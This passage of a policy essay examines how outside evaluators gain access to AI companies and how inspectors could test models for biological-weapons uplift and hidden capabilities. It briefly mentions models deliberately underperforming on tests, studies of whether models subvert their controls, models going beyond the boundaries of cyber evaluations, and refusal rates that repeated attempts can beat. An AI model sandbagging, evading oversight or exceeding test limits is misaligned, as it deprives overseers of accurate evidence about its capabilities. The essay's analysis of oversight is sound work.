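4. The company does not retaliate, by lawsuit or by cutting off funds, when a finding is unflattering.
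5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The companies also signed a much looser text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged in it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving these outsiders far less than employee-like access.

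*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October. Yet in September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without company editing, and OpenAI had said much the same days later. Both companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that its established evaluators already chose what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones.

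Even so, this was a change from the contracts of a year earlier. In the excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors needed written approval to publish anything, and "confidential information" included everything they discovered by using an unreleased model. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment team. It told employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally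 privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

### OpenAI's November agreements

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings.

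Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access", to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal deployment and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms appear in Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes both organisations at length.

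Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An attested statement is worth more than one engineer's recollection because it comes from the company, which would have to answer for it if it proved false. But an employee's remark is most valuable when it contradicts the official account, and then the company has a strong reason not to attest.

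Staff may also be wary of talking to inspectors. In the autumn, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they answered the allegations in a public letter (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Whoever was right, their former colleagues now have a reason to hesitate before speaking to an outsider.

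Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the individual staff, pays for computing but not for Transluce's work, and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it.

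| | Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | As for highly privileged employees | Roughly that of the company's risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Team or time | Not specified | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Grounds for redaction | A short list of critical interests | Narrow categories, as announced | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
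| Further limit on publication | None | None announced | Staff statements need attestation or independent proof | Nothing about internal-only models |

OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz concludes the same about the whole programme, though he welcomes the choice of partners. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

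The difference matters because an employee can follow a lead, whereas an assessor with scoped access sees what the company has selected. If one of twenty checkpoints crosses a red line, an inspector who picks five at random has a 25% chance of including it. If the company picks the five, the chance may be zero, but the inspector's report will look the same.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the assessment's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and objected to a public statement while talks were continuing. The non-profit Nightingale judged the access too limited to assess the claims Apollo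 was supposed to test. Chen's reply leaves room for wider access later, so the two accounts may not directly conflict. But the November announcement had promised access to a range of models, records and monitoring systems, and Apollo's only way to obtain it was to complain.

### Who controls the report?

METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic, the company with the more generous terms, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

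Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this assessment, although the categories it had announced three weeks earlier were much narrower. The assessment may have run under terms separate from those announced. Either way, readers had to rely largely on METR's word for the central conclusions.

This comes close to the neutral inspector that Coe and Vaynman proposed for arms control, who learns everything and reports only the verdict. Here, however, the inspected company decides what to leave out, not the inspector. That is tolerable when the evaluator clears the company, because a sceptic can at least discount the finding. But if the evaluator accused the company of crossing a red line, the company would control most of the evidence, and could withhold it as a trade secret and then dismiss the accusation as unproven.

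Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. The committee is separate from the company's management but still part of OpenAI's structure. Sending the unredacted report to a regulator would help, because the regulator could act on it without publishing the company's secrets.

The bar on publishing findings about internal-only models is harder to justify when a finding concerns a red line. If Transluce found that such a model had crossed one, the committee would know, but the public could not be told until after the model's release. For some of the harms in question, that is too late.

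### What the law compels

The European Union has the strongest power to compel access. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows it to request access through an interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

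Article 92 does not itself give the Commission's experts a right to enter the building. The act mainly governs models that a company places on the European market, so it is unclear whether it covers models used only internally. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act goes further. It commits companies that sign it to having independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searches properly and finds nobody qualified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and Meta declined.

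California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also state how far they involved third-party evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

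SB 53 has more careful rules on redaction than most of the contracts. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who work on safety and report serious dangers to the authorities. It isn't clear that this protection covers an evaluator employed by another organisation.

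New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 subject to amendments, largely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law requires a company to admit an outside auditor.

Laws in other industries go further. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit each year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. American nuclear regulations entitle the government's resident inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Altman's phrase is almost the same, but a nuclear plant's owner cannot decide how much of the plant the access covers.

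### Access is not evidence

Some critics doubt that even generous access would prove much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection. An evaluator may read thousands of documents and still have no agreed way to reach a verdict from them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

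METR's staff saw a great deal of internal evidence at Anthropic, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about how to combine it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that the developer state specific safety claims and that the evaluator then try to verify or falsify each one. This settles what will be tested before the evaluation begins, much as a declaration does in arms control. It works less well for dangers the developer has not thought to make a claim about. Apollo also concedes that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

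### Who pays the inspectors, and who hires them next?

Another worry is whether evaluators are independent of the AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same names and funders recurring. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity with oil money paid for the inspectors of BP and Shell.

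Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, has many gaps. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they have just left the company or hope to join it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR revealed this in its own disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but the checklist question did not require it to.

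Goodfire's ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI put it in an awkward position. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and it now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

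METR has a fairly good case that it is financially independent of AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The independence of Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is harder to defend. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring its Claude models to business customers, which doesn't fit the forum's condition against other significant business.

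Shared funders and careers do not prove that any particular finding is wrong, and Bak-Coleman's complaint is about structure and public trust. Apollo criticised OpenAI publicly a few weeks into a pilot that it depends on OpenAI to continue, which is some evidence against that complaint. It is also hard to find people who understand how a frontier model is trained but have never worked for or with a company that trains one.

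Inspectors' dependence on the company for future access is a harder problem, and disclosing it does not solve it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not yet agreed on the terms. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while it needs OpenAI's agreement for the next stage. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but those examiners do not need the bank's permission to return.

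### Letting inspectors in without letting the weights out

Companies have reason to be cautious about access, because an evaluator could copy the weights or take knowledge of the company's training methods to a competitor. Testing can also go wrong. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external partners had reported incidents of models going beyond the intended boundaries of their cyber evaluations. Some cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards.

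Stan reports that the measures under discussion include having company staff watch evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would reduce leaks and some conflicts of interest, but it would also shrink a small pool of experts and make it harder to compare companies. Having staff watch evaluators would do more damage, because few employees will speak frankly to an evaluator while company staff are watching.

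To prevent theft, Casper and colleagues had already proposed "de facto white-box access", which lets an auditor run almost any analysis on a model's weights, including computing gradients and training the model further, without being able to copy them. The company could provide this through a remote interface or in a secure room on its premises, backed by contracts like those that bind financial auditors.

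Researchers can already study the internals of models remotely when the weights are public. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) describes a system in which researchers write an experiment on a model's internal activity and send it to a shared computing cluster, which runs it and returns the results. A company could offer the same access to a model whose weights are secret, provided it checked that the results did not leak the weights piece by piece.

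The inspector needs to know that the company ran the experiment faithfully and on the right model. A secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its working memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, can provide part of this assurance. The company loads the weights and the inspector loads the test. The chip issues a signed record of the hashes of both and releases only the results both sides have agreed to share. The company never sees the test, so it can't train the model to pass it, and the inspector never holds the weights.

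An enclave can't protect information that evaluators remember, so OpenAI's protocols rely on a cooling-off period for that.

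## Can an inspector establish that a model gives real help with biological weapons?

An inspector can show fairly easily that a model knows a great deal about dangerous biology. Showing that this knowledge would help someone make a weapon is much harder, because nobody can responsibly test it by having people try to make one. Inspectors have to rely on substitutes, which range from exam questions to laboratory work with harmless materials. With any of these, they have to make some assumptions to conclude that the model gives real help.

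| Evidence | What it measures | What an inspector must assume to call it uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | What the model knows | A novice would ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and manage the work by hand |
| Expert red-teaming | How useful experts find the model | Experts can judge what the same help would do for someone else |
| Long tasks graded by specialists | The quality of a plan or design made with the model | The plan would work, and the team could not have made it alone |
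| Randomised laboratory trial | Whether people with the model succeed more often | Harmless tasks can stand in for a weapon, and volunteers for an attacker |

### Exams, experts and long tasks

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of virology questions that include images. Anthropic puts the average expert's score at 0.221 out of 1, and its Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

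*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three practical jobs that combine biology with programming, such as writing code to run laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three, although the agents did less well on a job that needed original reasoning.

Companies used to rely on low scores in such tests to help rule out danger, because a model that scores below experts has little rare knowledge to pass on, unless it is deliberately underperforming. Frontier models now score too high for the tests to serve this purpose. But a high score doesn't establish that a model gives real help, because a novice may be unable to use what the model knows.

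In red-teaming, specialists try to develop a dangerous plan with the model's help and then rate how much it contributed. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few chemists, replacing one could have changed the overall result considerably.

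Experts may also overrate what a novice would get from the same answers. Anthropic's reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors and guessed figures in the model's answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

Longer tasks are closer to a real project. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, ran an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model had apparently made up for much of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how well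 they would have done without it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but that is only their opinion.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

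Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

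The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial, was completion of the three middle tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

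Other measures were more favourable to AI, though none showed a dramatic effect.

- The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures for growing cells were 79.7% and 62.5%, and this difference was significant.
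- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether AI helped. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. This is a reason to discount the seven-out-of-nine figure from the crop disease exercise.

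### How many people would settle it?

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference large enough to detect with about 75 people per group. The actual rates were so low that the main result is based on nine successes.

For a simple comparison of two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

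The 1.96 sets the usual standard of proof, under which a useless model would produce a "significant" difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, then:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

So an inspector would need about 860 people in all. If the model had made twice as many novices succeed, the trial, with 76 people in each group, would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

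Hong and colleagues calculate a somewhat higher chance of detecting an improvement. Starting from the 6.6% success rate they observed, they put that chance at 36% if the odds of success double and 73% if the odds triple. The difference probably comes mostly from their one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and so detects it more easily.

The number of participants needed also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the developer must show that its model raises novices' success rate by less than five percentage points. If the model adds nothing and both groups succeed 5% of the time, the trial needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance that its 95% confidence interval excludes a five-point rise. A trial with 76 per group would usually be inconclusive, which counts against the developer under this rule. If the inspector must prove uplift instead, the developer can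 carry on after the same inconclusive result.

Time is a bigger obstacle to larger trials than money. This trial cost $1.9 million, by METR's account, and at the same cost per person a trial with 860 people would cost about $11 million. But preparing and running this one took four people more than a year of full-time work, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. A METR post by one of the trial's authors proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict anything. The author accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. It does not work for a release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

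### Why did expert-level models help so little?

One obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that a chatbot can't easily teach in words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some participants also used the models poorly. Models can interpret photographs of an experiment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. The models also made mistakes, frequently giving participants the wrong sequences and materials when they asked for help with assembling DNA.

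Another experiment helps to separate these explanations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, reports that this study had 57 novices and used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) These models therefore helped novices a lot with work on a computer, which suggests that much of the difficulty in the laboratory trial lay in the physical work. The comparison is rough, because the people and problems were different.

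The laboratory result is more than a year old, and there are good reasons to think it may not hold for the models of late 2026. Many participants failed to assemble DNA partly because the models made mistakes, but designing DNA fragments is one of the three tasks at which the agents in *ABC-Bench* beat the median expert. Agents that can program laboratory robots might also do some of the work that novices failed to do by hand. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

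A more recent trial adds little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a study in which 20 novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave more help than a rival, Kimi K3. It acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one outlier had a large influence, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift".

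The data can't support that. Comparing two models doesn't show that both are harmless, because two models that perform equally well could both be harmful. The trial was also tiny. For example, in a pass-or-fail trial with ten people in each group, if nobody in one group passes, at least five in the other must pass for the difference to be significant by the usual standard. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. These trials should be more informative if they are large enough.

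### How Anthropic words its thresholds

An inspector also needs to know how much uplift is too much. Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

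"Significantly" doesn't specify a number, and choosing one is hard. If the threshold is a multiple, the result depends heavily on how well people do without AI. A fourfold rise could mean going from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, and it is impossible if the control group already succeeds 30% of the time. Uplift in a trial also doesn't translate directly into danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasts are also opinions, and earlier forecasts from the same project put success rates at 12% and 27% for a trial in which both groups ended up below 7%.

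Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its models cross CB-1, so it treats them as if they do and adds safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. Treating an uncertain case as over the threshold is sensible when the consequence is extra protection. Under a red line, however, the developer would have to withdraw the model, so it would have good reason to demand proof first.

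The CB-2 decisions rest even more on judgement. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two automated tests with unpublished data from the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model designed and assessed RNA sequences and matched the top performers among 57 people at the high end of the American job market. It also passed the benchmark Anthropic had set for the other test. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2, because red-teamers found that it rarely had new ideas, went along with weak questions and sometimes misrepresented published research.

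That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because Anthropic had described both tests as measuring skills that are necessary but not sufficient. But the model passed the tests that had numerical benchmarks, and the verdict depended on weaknesses that had none. Anthropic also notes that most red-teamers used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, which may have shown the weaknesses more strongly than the final model. If so, their results would make the final model look safer than it is, and Anthropic says it is modestly less confident as a result.

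The threshold has also moved. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, notes that CB-2 previously focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but assisting experts is a lower bar than replacing one. A model that gives a team of experts a lot of help but can't replace a leading specialist might meet the old wording but not the new one. An inspector would need a definition that the developer couldn't revise alone.

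### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects to the method, which he describes as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

In the results he quotes, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 in a 16-hour exercise would take 15 working days to reproduce without it. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. But in a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a rule for combining these results, an outsider can't say how close the model came.

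Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that have kept these models below the threshold, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Anthropic found that better prompting and software tools already reduce some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. If users improve on those methods after release, a model that an inspector correctly cleared could cross the threshold without any change to its weights.

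Anthropic has partly hedged against this by giving its Mythos models stronger safeguards than a CB-1 rating requires. If it has misjudged CB-2, the public product still has some protection. These safeguards reduce the danger from a missed violation, but they don't help an inspector detect one.

### Who judged, and what could an outsider check?

Outside organisations supplied a good deal of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic combined it and made the decision.

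| Evidence | Who supplied or judged it | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote them | A version of the model that does not refuse |
| RNA design | Dyno Therapeutics set and graded the task | Dyno's cooperation, because its data are secret |
| Red-team ratings | Experts inside and outside Anthropic | The transcripts and a second panel |
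| Crop disease plans | Frontier Design Group ran the exercise, with independent graders | The plans, the grading scheme and ideally a group without AI |
| Decision on CB-2 | Anthropic | All of the above and a rule for weighing it |

An inspector with the right version of the model could therefore repeat the knowledge tests fairly easily, but these tests reveal the least about uplift. The published scores would not be enough to challenge the CB-2 decision. The inspector would need to read what the red-teamers saw and find other specialists willing to rate it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the fuller argument, but the company removed some material from the public version.

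Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators who tested the model before release. Such testing lets outsiders help produce the evidence but gives them no say in setting the threshold. A company may also decide how much evidence to collect. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

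### The model or the product?

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply to use Mythos. Whether either breaks a red line on biological weapons depends on what the line covers.

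A red line on the model applies regardless of its safeguards. If the wording resembled CB-1, Anthropic's own cautious classification would put several models now on sale under suspicion of crossing it. A red line on the product would let the company sell those models as long as the safeguards work, so an inspector would have to check the filters that screen conversations, the vetting of customers who get exemptions, and the security that prevents theft of the weights. If the weights are public, the distinction largely disappears, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

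A product can also change quickly while its model stays the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Because the model had not changed, an inspector would have had to reassess only the product.

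A high refusal rate can be misleading, although counting refusals is the usual way to test safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of how well models refuse risky biology requests. If a system refuses 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The rate also doesn't show whether that answer was useful. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) also treats refusal rates as too coarse. It scores the answers themselves, but says that claims about human capability need other kinds of evidence.

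An uplift trial would be the natural next step, but it is hard to test a product this way. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so their result applies to the model and not the product. Switching the filters on would not be enough, because safeguards are supposed to let harmless work through. A trial that uses harmless tasks may never trigger them, and one that uses dangerous tasks would be hard to justify.

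Real use provides some evidence that is unavailable from trials. In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Such cases show that the company's monitoring catches some suspicious users, but not how many it misses. They also show only that the research "could support" weapons development, since it may have a peaceful purpose. An inspector would need the company's records to judge even this.

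### Scarce experts and secret tests

METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint on trials than money, and expects trials with experts to be substantially harder than trials with novices. This is a problem for a line like CB-2, because an inspector testing whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist would ideally compare teams that have the model with teams that have the specialist. There are by definition very few such specialists, and they are unlikely to have weeks to spare for every new release.

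Some of the relevant knowledge is also classified. The people best able to judge whether a plan would work may have gained their expertise in government biodefence programmes, and may not be free to explain their verdict to a company or a foreign inspector. An international inspectorate would have an even harder time, because its staff would come from rival states and the transcripts that best prove a violation would also be the most useful to a weapons programme. Arms inspectors faced the same problem with missile designs, although using those designs also requires a factory.

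The tests also have to stay secret for their results to be reliable. If questions leak into training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers, which could cause a false alarm. A developer that knew the questions could also train the model to fail them. Dyno's unpublished sequences guard against leaks, but not against a dishonest developer, because Anthropic runs the tasks on its own models and can see them.

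Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from checking whether it is any good. Anthropic now plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening, because the automatic grading may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. Outsiders know about this flaw because Anthropic disclosed it. If an inspector had used the same test to accuse a developer, the developer would reasonably have asked to see the grading. The inspector would then have had to either expose the test or ask everyone to take the accusation on trust.

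## Can an inspector show that a dangerous capability is absent?

An inspector can prove that a model has a capability if it succeeds once in a sound test, but repeated failures show only that those attempts failed. To clear a model under a red line on a capability, the inspector still has to conclude that the model lacks it.

One inequality captures the problem. Call a "method" any combination of prompts, tools, attempts and extra training that a tester could use. A model's real capability is the best score that any method would produce, so:

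best score among the methods tried ≤ best score among all possible methods

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. The model may be capable of more than the test showed if the testers made too little effort, the model underperformed on purpose, or someone improved it after the test.

Successes need checking too. *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that models sometimes score well by finding answers online or in files that the testers left behind. Models can also succeed by luck, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. An inspector can catch a false success by reading the transcript or repeating the run,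 but the transcript of a failure doesn't show what a better method would have achieved.

### How much difference does effort make?

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it a command line or internet access, and generating several answers and choosing the best. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a short time.

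Letting a model work for longer can change the result a great deal. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports models' 80% time horizon, which is the length of task they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On hacking tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours with 50 million. If a red line had been set at two hours, an inspector would have found the model under it with the smaller budget and over it with the larger one.

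Token budgets matter much less for some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points. On a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark barely changed.

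Models scored higher on all five benchmarks studied when they could submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained 25 points over their first answers when they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. An inspector should therefore ask what feedback a real attacker would get. A hacker can usually see at once whether a break-in has worked, so a hacking test that withholds this feedback from the model may understate the danger.

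Inspectors also need to know when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score *y* is still rising when the budget *B* runs out:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

*g* is the gain in percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would bring at the current rate. If the last doubling of the budget raised the score from 60% to 61%, *g* is about 3.3. The researchers regard anything below 1 as weak growth. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still above that level at 50 million tokens, so even this large budget was too small to show their limits. A flat curve is better evidence that a model has reached its limit, but time limits or poor software around the model can also flatten a curve.

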